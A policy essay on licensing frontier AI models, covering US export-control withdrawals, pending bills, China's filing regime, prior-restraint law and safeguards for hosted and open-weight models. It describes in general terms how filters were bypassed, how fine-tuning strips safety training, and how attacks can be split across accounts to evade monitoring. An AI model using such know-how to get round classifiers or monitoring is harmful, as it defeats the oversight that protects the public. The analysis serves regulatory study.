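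American drug regulation uses both rules. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency objects. The company may not sell the drug until the agency approves it, even if the decision is late. A trial involves few people and the agency can halt it, so letting one start by mistake does limited harm. By the same reasoning, a regulator's silence could be enough for a small hosted preview of Heron, which Larkspur can end within an hour, but not for publishing the weights.

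### The US system since June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, asked for a voluntary framework giving the government up to 30 days of early access to certain frontier models. Earlier drafts had allowed 90 days, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). The Center for American Progress quotes a passage of the order stating that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

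Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the department for its legal authority, technical evaluations and review process (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). They worried that the action could set a precedent for frontier AI regulation.

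OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Instead, at the government's request, it launched a limited preview for a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On July 8, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

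The administration finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, senators asked which laws the administration meant to rely on and which officials decide on a model's release, export or continued deployment. The framework was still secret on September 10 (CBS News, 2026) and on October 13 (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Conner could not establish which models it covers, who has access to the text, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

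The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because the government now decides who may use a new model early and when the public may have it. It says no single step creates the license, but a company that has just watched the government pull a competitor's models will treat a request as an order. The center, a liberal think tank and a harsh critic of the president, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Adam Conner wrote both the center's article and *The Many Open Questions*, so the two represent one critic's view. But Hashim and colleagues take a similar position, saying that a bill to require approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

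Under the White House's order, the framework is voluntary and nobody needs a permit. This seems right as a matter of law, since no statute stopped OpenAI from launching on June 26. In practice, the GPT-5.6 case had several parts of an approval process, because OpenAI showed the government the model's capabilities and waited for an answer. But there was no published standard, no appeal, and no public rule for what would happen if the government never replied. OpenAI therefore lacked most of the protections that a licensing law would normally give an applicant.

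Still, the only evidence for a settled system is one forced withdrawal, one delay of less than two weeks, and an inference about why OpenAI agreed to the delay. If a developer declined the government's request and launched on schedule, that would show how voluntary the framework is.

### Three bills in Congress

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who had published an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The third bill is the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues find that all three include a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations and a power to block dangerous models.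 The bills differ in when the government intervenes and who does the testing.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act (July version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | The developer needs approval | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | The developer needs no approval |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organizations, for the largest developers |
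| Open weights | Approval applies to release, which would normally include publishing weights | Testing comes before external deployment, which would normally include publishing weights | Publishing weights counts as a substantial modification |
| Internal use | The approval requirement is tied to release | Testing comes before internal deployment | An emergency order can suspend it |

The MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime. A requirement tied to release leaves a gap, since a developer could run a model internally for months before releasing it. The SAFE AI Act would close the gap by sending evaluators in before internal deployment. A coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute had asked the Senate for much the same thing in a letter of September 16. They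 called for independent examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally," and for binding standards set by the government.

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. This goes well beyond approving releases and starts to look like a license to develop. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but the draft's weakness is that most of its other measures would take 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators might not start until July 2028.

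The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, lets developers release models without government permission but allows the Commerce Secretary to stop them in an emergency. To do so, the Secretary must find that developing, deploying or internally using a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

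The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is present or impending. A risk can be present today even if the disaster would take years to arrive, so the definition, read literally, might cover any model that poses a catastrophic risk.

The Secretary would first serve Larkspur with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Larkspur would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close. An order served on September 1, 2027 would take effect that day. Larkspur would have until September 11 to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request, so by October 11 at the latest. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and let Larkspur see the information behind it.

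The 45-day provisional order expires on October 16. To keep Heron suspended, the Secretary has to issue a final order with a written finding before then. A final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. Larkspur could therefore lose about four and a half months before any renewal. The penalty for disobeying is up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, and willful violations are crimes.

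If the Secretary never rules on Larkspur's hearing request, there can be no final order, and the provisional one lapses on day 45. This protects developers from indefinite suspension, but an understaffed department could find a real danger and still have to allow the model back into use because it had not issued a final order in time.

An order can apply to particular users, purposes or means of access, so the Secretary could stop anonymous API customers from using Heron while still allowing hospitals to use it. The order automatically covers modified versions of the model, including retrained or compressed copies, and later models trained largely on the model's outputs. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. If Larkspur had published Heron's weights in June, the order would probably not bind a stranger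 who downloaded them in July, even though it would cover the stranger's copy.

The bill handles the publication of a model's weights better. It lists releasing the weights as an example of a substantial modification, if the release makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. A developer must publish a new transparency report before or when it deploys a substantially modified model. Larkspur could not rely in June on the report it wrote in March for the hosted version, but it would still not need anyone's consent to release the weights.

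### China's security assessment and filing

China has the most experience with approving AI services before public release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 17 requires providers of generative AI services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Regulators read this phrase to cover nearly any chatbot open to the public.

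China's release procedure has a name that translates as "filing," but it works more like a license. The company tests its own model and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The provincial office reviews them and passes the case to the national office, and the company can launch the service only once it has a filing number. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 but didn't open it to the public until August 31, when the first group of companies completed the procedure.

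The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024, 238 of which had completed the procedure that year. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025 and has kept growing. Services built on a model that has already been filed go through a simpler procedure. The 238 filings completed in 2024 are far more than any American tester has had to handle, and a US license would cover perhaps a few dozen models a year.

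Such numbers are possible partly because reviewers can apply the standard by counting. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document, since succeeded by a national standard, that required a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When people checked a sample of at least 1,000 answers, at least 90% had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. The questions were based on a list of risks that included discrimination, commercial violations and privacy, but started with content that violates "socialist core values," such as incitement to subvert state power.

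China's system shows that a government can run approvals on a large scale, but it is much weaker evidence that a government can recognize a dangerous model. A question bank can establish that a chatbot declines to discuss a banned subject, but it is a poor way to find out whether an agent could hack a power company. The assessment requirement also depends on how a model is deployed. The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover internal use. It is less clear whether they cover publishing weights. A developer that only publishes weights is arguably not providing a service, but a company that builds a public chatbot on them has to go through the procedure. Article 17 evidently hasn't stopped Chinese developers from publishing many of the world's most capable open models.

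### Is there a standard to license against?

A regulator that refuses a permit has to be able to say which test the model failed. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, considers simply paying CAISI to test models for catastrophic risk, but objects that "the tests don't exist yet." It favors licensed private verifiers, who would have to develop the tests.

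The standard in the July FRONTIER Act illustrates the difficulty. Verifiers would check whether a developer has reduced risk far enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose Heron would bring benefits worth $2 billion, and the catastrophe that worries everyone would cost $100 billion. The two sides balance when the chance of catastrophe is 2%:

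$2 billion ÷ $100 billion = 0.02.

If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is $100 million and Heron passes easily. If it is 10%, the expected loss is $10 billion and Heron fails badly. A laboratory test can show that Heron helps a biology student through a difficult protocol, but officials could not use any test now available to determine whether the chance is 0.1% or 10%. Two honest verifiers could look at the same results and disagree by a factor of 100. The estimate of the benefits would be no more reliable, and the developer would supply it.

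Supporters of licensing have a decent reply. A regulator could test for a few specific capabilities, such as helping an untrained person make a known pathogen, and refuse models that show them unless the safeguards hold up under attack. This is easier than judging whether a model is "safe" in general. The tests would miss dangers nobody has thought of, but they would give developers a standard to meet and courts a decision they could review. I think the objection is nearly decisive against a license that depends on general safety, but much weaker against one that depends on a short list of tests.

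### Who would do the testing?

Even a good standard needs people to apply it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong forum analysis, points out that the July bill creates the office of the Under Secretary, who would run the scheme, with a single line in its definitions. The U.S. House text gives this official 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers and what counts as a substantial modification.

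The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* relies on competition to supply the extra testers. The idea goes back to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark for "regulatory markets," in which the government sets the objectives and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. Verifiers would build up track records, and developers would avoid those known to be slow, incompetent or expensive. The Commerce Department could revoke the license of any verifier that did biased or shoddy work.

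Developers have little reason to hire a verifier known for being strict, so a verifier's only incentive to be strict is the threat of losing its license. The July bill makes that threat fairly serious by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended a fix that the developer didn't carry out. But catastrophes are rare, so a lax verifier could do good business for years before anyone found out. The bill also shields licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes another reason to be careful.

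With so few frontier laboratories, it may be simpler for the government to assess the models itself. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that at the present scale a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. That depends on Congress paying for it. CAISI's budget is tiny compared with what the companies spend, and the companies want to hire the same people who can run these tests.

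### Political abuse

An administration of either party could use the power to approve models to reward friends and punish critics. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic one, a trusted partner with early access to a new model before an election. It also imagines a president who holds back one company's release but allows a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family has invested. The center points to a dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic that had been going on since February.

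The center wants Congress to grant the government temporary power over model releases, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Its account of the summer supports this, because the administration controlled two releases without any licensing law. If Congress passed no law, the administration would keep that discretion.

The July FRONTIER Act has several of these protections. The Secretary would have to give reasons, send each order to Congress within three days and publish final orders, with redactions where necessary. The bill would also make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could try to avoid this procedure by citing another reason, such as foreign access to a sensitive technology. That would not work if catastrophic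 risk were a substantial part of the real reason, but a company would have to prove that it was.

The rules on appeal have a bigger gap. A court can't review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. If the Secretary suspends a model and lets the order lapse after 45 days, there is never a final order, so the company can bring only certain constitutional claims to court. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts, but competitors release new models every few weeks, and a hostile official might think one 45-day suspension was enough. Letting a judge review a provisional order within, say, a week would close the gap without slowing the government much, because the order could stay in force during the review.

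The Next Web reported that under Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Requiring this gives better protection against a vindictive official, but less against a model that is already causing damage. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

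### The rule against prior restraint

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop people from saying or publishing something rather than punishing them afterward. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court wrote that there is a heavy presumption against the constitutionality of any such system. Requiring a license to release a model would be a prior restraint if releasing a model is speech, but no court has settled whether it is.

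The best precedents for developers come from the 1990s, when the US government required a license to export encryption software, which could include posting it online. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the rule was an unlawful prior restraint on publishing source code, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Publishing weights looks much like posting source code, while selling access through an API looks more like running a service. The First Amendment argument against licensing is therefore probably strongest for published weights, which are also the hardest kind of release for a regulator to undo.

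The government would answer that people don't read model weights. Source code explains a method to a trained reader, while a file of 400 billion numbers mainly makes a computer do something, and a rule about what it does need not restrict ideas. Whether a model's outputs are speech is a separate question. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. I expect courts to give model releases some protection and then argue about how much, but this is a guess about unsettled law.

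Even a licensing system for speech can survive a constitutional challenge if its procedure is good enough. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court held that the censor must decide within a short, fixed time, and that to block a film it must go to court and bear the burden of proof there. The court must then rule promptly. A law that treats the regulator's silence as refusal and gives no quick access to a judge would fail this test. The 45-day gap in the July FRONTIER Act might fail it too. The bill does let companies argue at any time that the section itself is unconstitutional, but that is harder than showing that a particular order was a mistake.

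*Bantam Books* may matter even more for the present US arrangement. A Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors letters that listed titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and mentioned that it could recommend prosecution. The distributors stopped selling the books, and the Supreme Court treated the scheme as an unconstitutional system of informal censorship, even though they had been formally free to ignore the letters. A developer challenging the August framework would probably begin with this case. It would first have to persuade a court that a model is enough like a book for the precedent to apply, and be willing to sue the government that reviews its next release.

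## Models offered through an API or app

As long as a provider keeps a model's weights on its own servers, every request to the model goes through the provider's systems, so the provider has several ways to control how people use it.

The table pairs each of these powers with a duty that a regulator could impose and evidence it could ask for before release.

| What the provider can do | Possible duty | Evidence before release |
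|---|---|---|
| Check identity | Verify customers before they can use the riskiest functions | A trial in which testers apply with false or borrowed documents |
| Limit or stage access | Start with vetted users and expand in steps | Admission criteria, security rules for users, and the results that would justify the next step |
| Filter requests | Block defined kinds of dangerous request | Outside tests of how many attacks get through and how many harmless requests the filter blocks |
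| Keep logs | Keep requests and answers for a fixed time, or provide equivalent monitoring | The deletion schedule, and a record of which employees can read the logs |
| Detect misuse | Look for patterns across requests and accounts, and report serious cases | The time it takes to notice a mock attack spread over several accounts |
| Patch | Fix serious faults by a deadline and test again | A rehearsal, timed from the first report to a working fix |
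| Withdraw | Turn off all or part of the service on order | A drill that includes cloud partners, and a fallback for customers |

Much of this evidence comes from trials. California and New York require companies to write safety frameworks, but a company can describe an excellent misuse team in its framework without showing whether the team would notice an attack.

Anthropic had to use most of these powers within a month. It launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, disabled them on June 12 after a government order, improved Fable's filters, and restored both by July 1.

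### Filters that pass requests to a weaker model

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable to everyone, with filters, and Mythos to a small group of security organizations, with some of the filters removed. The filters are classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests and answers. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers it instead, and the user gets a notice. The same happens with suspected distillation, which means training a competing model on Fable's answers. Anthropic said at launch that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

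A flagged user still gets a decent answer, so a false alarm does less harm than if the model refused. Anthropic could therefore make the filters very sensitive, and it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

A sensitive filter flags many harmless sessions, so a flag is weak evidence that a user is misusing the model. Suppose Larkspur's fictional model, Heron, handles a million sessions a day and its filter flags 40,000 of them (4%). If 100 sessions are malicious and the filter catches them all, 39,900 of the flagged sessions, or 99.75%, are harmless. It would be reasonable to require Larkspur to block flagged requests, but requiring it to report every flagged user to the police would mean reporting tens of thousands of innocent people a day.

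The filters also miss things. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behavior. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test. Anthropic thinks nobody can rule out such jailbreaks completely and tries to make them slow and expensive to find. If Anthropic is right, requiring an unbreakable filter for a license would stop every release. A regulator could instead ask how many hours of skilled work a bypass takes and what an attacker gains from it.

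### Staged access through Project Glasswing

Anthropic had begun by releasing an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, much more narrowly. On April 7, its *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced a program that gave the model to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The partners were to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had similar tools.

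By June 2 the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements before getting access. Their head start may be short, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It also said the bottleneck had become checking, disclosing and patching the flaws rather than finding them.

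On October 6 the company replaced this invitation list with three tiers that security professionals can apply for. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

| Tier | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals doing defensive work | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organizations that carry out authorized attacks to test security | Up to 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are running late |
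| Specialized Access | Organizations that test critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the top tier. Approval at any tier covers security work on the customer's own systems and independent research, such as looking for flaws that other companies pay outsiders to report. A security firm serving clients needs separate approval for each service, and Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let those clients prompt the model themselves. Without that restriction, a vetted company could resell access to users Anthropic hasn't vetted. OpenAI has a comparable program, Trusted Access for Cyber, that bases access on identity and trust.

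A regulator that made staging a condition of a license would have to decide who chooses the users. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relayed a CNBC report that both companies now needed government approval for their partner lists, although the White House called participation voluntary. Early access to a model that finds security flaws is valuable, so whoever controls the list can favor some companies over their competitors. Published criteria, like those for Anthropic's tiers, at least let rejected applicants see which requirements they didn't meet. An appeal to someone outside the company would also help, since Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

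### The withdrawal of June 2026

The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instruction that the company get a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located." The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the order covered its own foreign employees and that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

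The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable's filters. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the government's account, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. By that account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, Anthropic refused, and the export control was a last resort against a flaw that could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic's account is that the technique got Fable to find some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

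If Anthropic's test results are right, the shutdown removed very little danger. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but they are specific and another laboratory could repeat them. The government has published nothing comparable. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time." On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve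 Fable 5," according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for future models. The department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

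The recall was a technical success. Within hours of getting a letter, Anthropic turned off a model available to hundreds of millions of people. But the order was far broader than the problem. The concern was one method of getting past a filter, and Anthropic eventually fixed it with a better filter, which it says blocks the method in over 99% of cases. The new filter also sends more routine coding and debugging requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic could perhaps have sent all coding requests to Opus 4.8 and left the rest of Fable running while it trained the new filter.

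Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks proportionate remedies for such problems. A regulator could prepare such remedies by asking each provider before release which functions it can turn off separately, and how quickly. It would also need a way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic is drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks by what an attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to find. Such a scale would help officials decide when to act, though someone other than the model's developer should do the scoring.

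The legal basis for the order is also uncertain. Export law clearly fits weights better than hosted access, because API customers never receive the weights. Rozenshtein notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software, and that the House passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat a model's answer as a release of the model's technology. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23. A government that wants a dependable power to recall hosted models should probably get it from the legislature. Anthropic says it supports such a power if the process is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

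### What an identity check can establish

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks that the company is introducing for some uses. An individual shows a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

These checks would have only partly satisfied the June order. The order exempted lawful permanent residents of the United States, so a French citizen with a green card could still use Fable, but her passport alone would have made her look ineligible. Anthropic also accepts driver's licenses, which in the United States usually don't show whether the holder is a citizen. For a business customer, Anthropic would have needed the nationality and immigration status of every employee with access, and perhaps of everyone using the customer's own product. A regulator that might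 restrict a model by nationality would have to tell providers in advance what to collect. It should have a strong reason for requiring this, because providers would be gathering immigration data on a very large number of people.

Identity checks are more useful for confirming that a customer is who it claims to be. But a verified customer can still lend an account to someone else or lose an API key, the code that lets software use the model. Anthropic's security program therefore also requires applicants to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15 even the lowest tier will no longer allow long-lived keys.

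The risk to privacy is considerable. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and legal trouble, often because they don't want to ask anyone they know. Linking those conversations to a passport and a photograph of the user's face creates a record that a thief, a divorce lawyer or a hostile government might want. Anthropic reduces the risk by leaving the images with a contractor, Persona, although Anthropic's staff can view them when necessary, for example during an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on the images.

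The best protection is to check fewer people. Asking for help with a cover letter doesn't justify a passport check, but asking a model to write working exploits might. According to Techzine, Anthropic's revised privacy policy lets it ask consumers for identification "in certain circumstances" but doesn't specify them. A law requiring identity checks should list the circumstances and set a deadline for deleting the images collected.

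### Logs and the misuse they reveal

An attacker can divide a job into requests that each look harmless. For example, one account might ask how a piece of hospital software handles passwords, another might ask for help with a crash in the same software, and a third might ask for a script that repeats the crash on many machines. A filter that judges each request separately may let all three through. Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives misuse that is visible only across many requests as the reason for keeping data. For its most capable models, including Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company by default stores requests and answers for at least 30 days, then deletes them unless a safety investigation or the law requires otherwise. Automated systems review the stored data.

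Many businesses that had arranged for providers to keep none of their data objected to the retention requirement. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt them because of privacy rules. Despite the headline, Anthropic still keeps data for 30 days by default, but eligible businesses can temporarily use Fable for their own internal work without Anthropic storing their data. A longer-term option, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, is due to roll out in phases from the fall of 2026. According to The Stack, customers will be able to keep the monitoring data on infrastructure they control, and Anthropic will provide the automated monitoring. OpenAI offers its most capable models to approved businesses without logging their requests.

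Letting customers keep their own logs would suit a hospital, which has patients' records to protect and little reason to hack anyone. It would be much less suitable for an unknown company with a new account and a rented server, because a customer who is an attacker would control the evidence. It would also make it harder to connect three accounts at three different companies. A regulator could require either a fixed retention period or monitoring that performs as well in a test, and allow the second option only for customers the provider has vetted. The test could be a mock attack like the one above.

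Logs can cause harm, so a law that requires companies to keep them needs to set a maximum period as well as a minimum. Anthropic says that it records every time an employee looks at the stored data and that it doesn't use the data to train models. Both would be sensible legal conditions. Without the restriction on training, a company could use a safety law as an excuse to collect training data.

### Consumer apps and business APIs

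Identity checks and logs work differently for an app and an API because the provider has a different relationship with the user. In its own app, the provider deals directly with users, so it can check their age, explain why a filter blocked something, and suspend one account without affecting anyone else. An API customer may be a travel company with two million users of its own. The provider has a contract with the company but doesn't know its users.

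If a law required the provider to verify every end user, the travel company would have to send it two million identity documents, mostly from people asking about flights. The provider would also find it hard to meet a duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine, because the travel company designs the screen. Both duties suit a consumer app, but for a business API they belong with the company that runs the product. The law could still require the provider to verify that company, ask what it is building, and make it pass on serious complaints.

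Rules on replacing keys and limiting the number of approved staff make sense for an organization that uses the API and has an administrator, but not for a consumer with one password. Suspending an API account also needs more care, because if one traveler misuses the travel company's chatbot and the provider closes the company's account, two million people lose the service. An API customer could avoid this by sending the provider a random code for each user instead of a name. The provider could then block one user's code, and the travel company would look up the real person only if there were an investigation.

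### Does an off switch justify lighter review?

There is a good argument for reviewing hosted models less strictly before release. Real users find problems that testers miss or would not think to look for. If the provider can undo a release, a mistake does less harm, so a regulator can allow the release sooner and monitor the model in use. The June withdrawal supports this argument to the extent that the shutdown worked and Anthropic improved the filter before turning Fable back on.

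However, the switch limits harm only after someone has noticed the problem and decided to act:

exposure = time to notice + time to decide + time to switch off.

Suppose attackers begin misusing Heron, and Larkspur takes 20 days to notice, three days to decide what to do, and an hour to turn the model off. The misuse lasts 553 hours. Turning the model off instantly would save only one of them, while noticing in two days instead of 20 would cut the total by 78%. A regulator that accepts lighter review because a provider can withdraw its model should therefore ask mainly about how the provider detects misuse. In Fable's case, Amazon found the bypass, and Anthropic can't count on a business partner to find the next one. If a provider takes longer than 30 days to notice misuse, it may also have deleted the first requests under its own retention rule.

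Some harm happens too quickly for a provider to prevent it by shutting a model off. Someone who gets a working exploit or a recipe for a pathogen from a model still has it after the model goes offline. If a model could provide either in one afternoon, the ability to shut it off does little to limit the harm, and a regulator should test the model and its filters before release about as thoroughly as if the provider couldn't shut it off.

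The argument also depends on the provider having the only copy of the model. If someone steals the weights, the provider can turn off its own service but not the thief's, so a review of a hosted model should include the security of the weights. Without stealing the weights, a competitor could still copy some of the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, and withdrawing the original would not affect that copy. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to copy Claude this way.

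Customers' reliance on a model also makes a provider or regulator reluctant to shut it off. Hogue-Spears, in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, writes that production workflows "went dark overnight" when Anthropic suspended its models. Gartner considered the immediate impact limited, since Fable had been available for only three days. Both can be true, but Fable's short availability made June an easy case. After two years, hospitals and banks might have built thousands of systems around a model, and an official would have to weigh a possible cyberattack against the certain disruption of shutting it off. CEPA points out that even the short June shutdown hurt the people defending networks against attack.

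Preparing to switch to another model is partly the customer's job. Forrester's *Total Recall* recommends software layers that can send work to a different provider, tested fallback models, and a list of every process that depends on a particular model. A small clinic probably won't do this. The provider can help by keeping an older model available, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8, and a regulator could require this, along with notice to customers, wherever the danger allows. The provider should rehearse withdrawing its model every year, because a withdrawal that would have caused little disruption at launch may cause much more once customers rely on the model.

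## Models released with downloadable weights

Larkspur, the fictional developer, can switch off its hosted model, Heron, within an hour. After it publishes the weights on June 1, 2027, it can switch off only its own copy.

### What a developer gives up

At two bytes per parameter, Heron's 400 billion parameters take up about 800 gigabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can download that in under two hours, and anyone who has the file can pass it on. Even if Larkspur found a serious flaw on June 2 and took the file down, an attacker could already have a copy.

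Larkspur also loses most of its safeguards. Anyone who downloads Heron can leave out the filters. The model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests, comes with the weights, but Tse and colleagues report that a small amount of further training on harmful examples can undo it. People can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they retrain it on harmless data.

A professional team can remove the safeguards from a model of Heron's size once and publish the result. Anyone with enough hardware can then run it, even though most people couldn't retrain the model themselves. A regulator should therefore ask what a skilled and well-funded group could do with the weights.

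Larkspur can't see how people use the downloaded copies, but it can look for indirect signs, such as the misuse of similar hosted models or altered versions of Heron that people post publicly. It can also hide a fingerprint in the weights to help trace copies, or a watermark in the text Heron generates. Both are harder to maintain once other people can change the weights.

A developer can attach terms that forbid dangerous uses, but it can't easily enforce them against people whose use it can't monitor. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations, give the example of Meta, whose open models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the terms.

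### What open weights make possible

Researchers who study how a model works internally often need its weights, because an API returns only the model's answers. With the weights, outsiders can also check a developer's claims and repeat experiments on a model that won't change or disappear. Red teams can attack the model with the same tools a real attacker would have.

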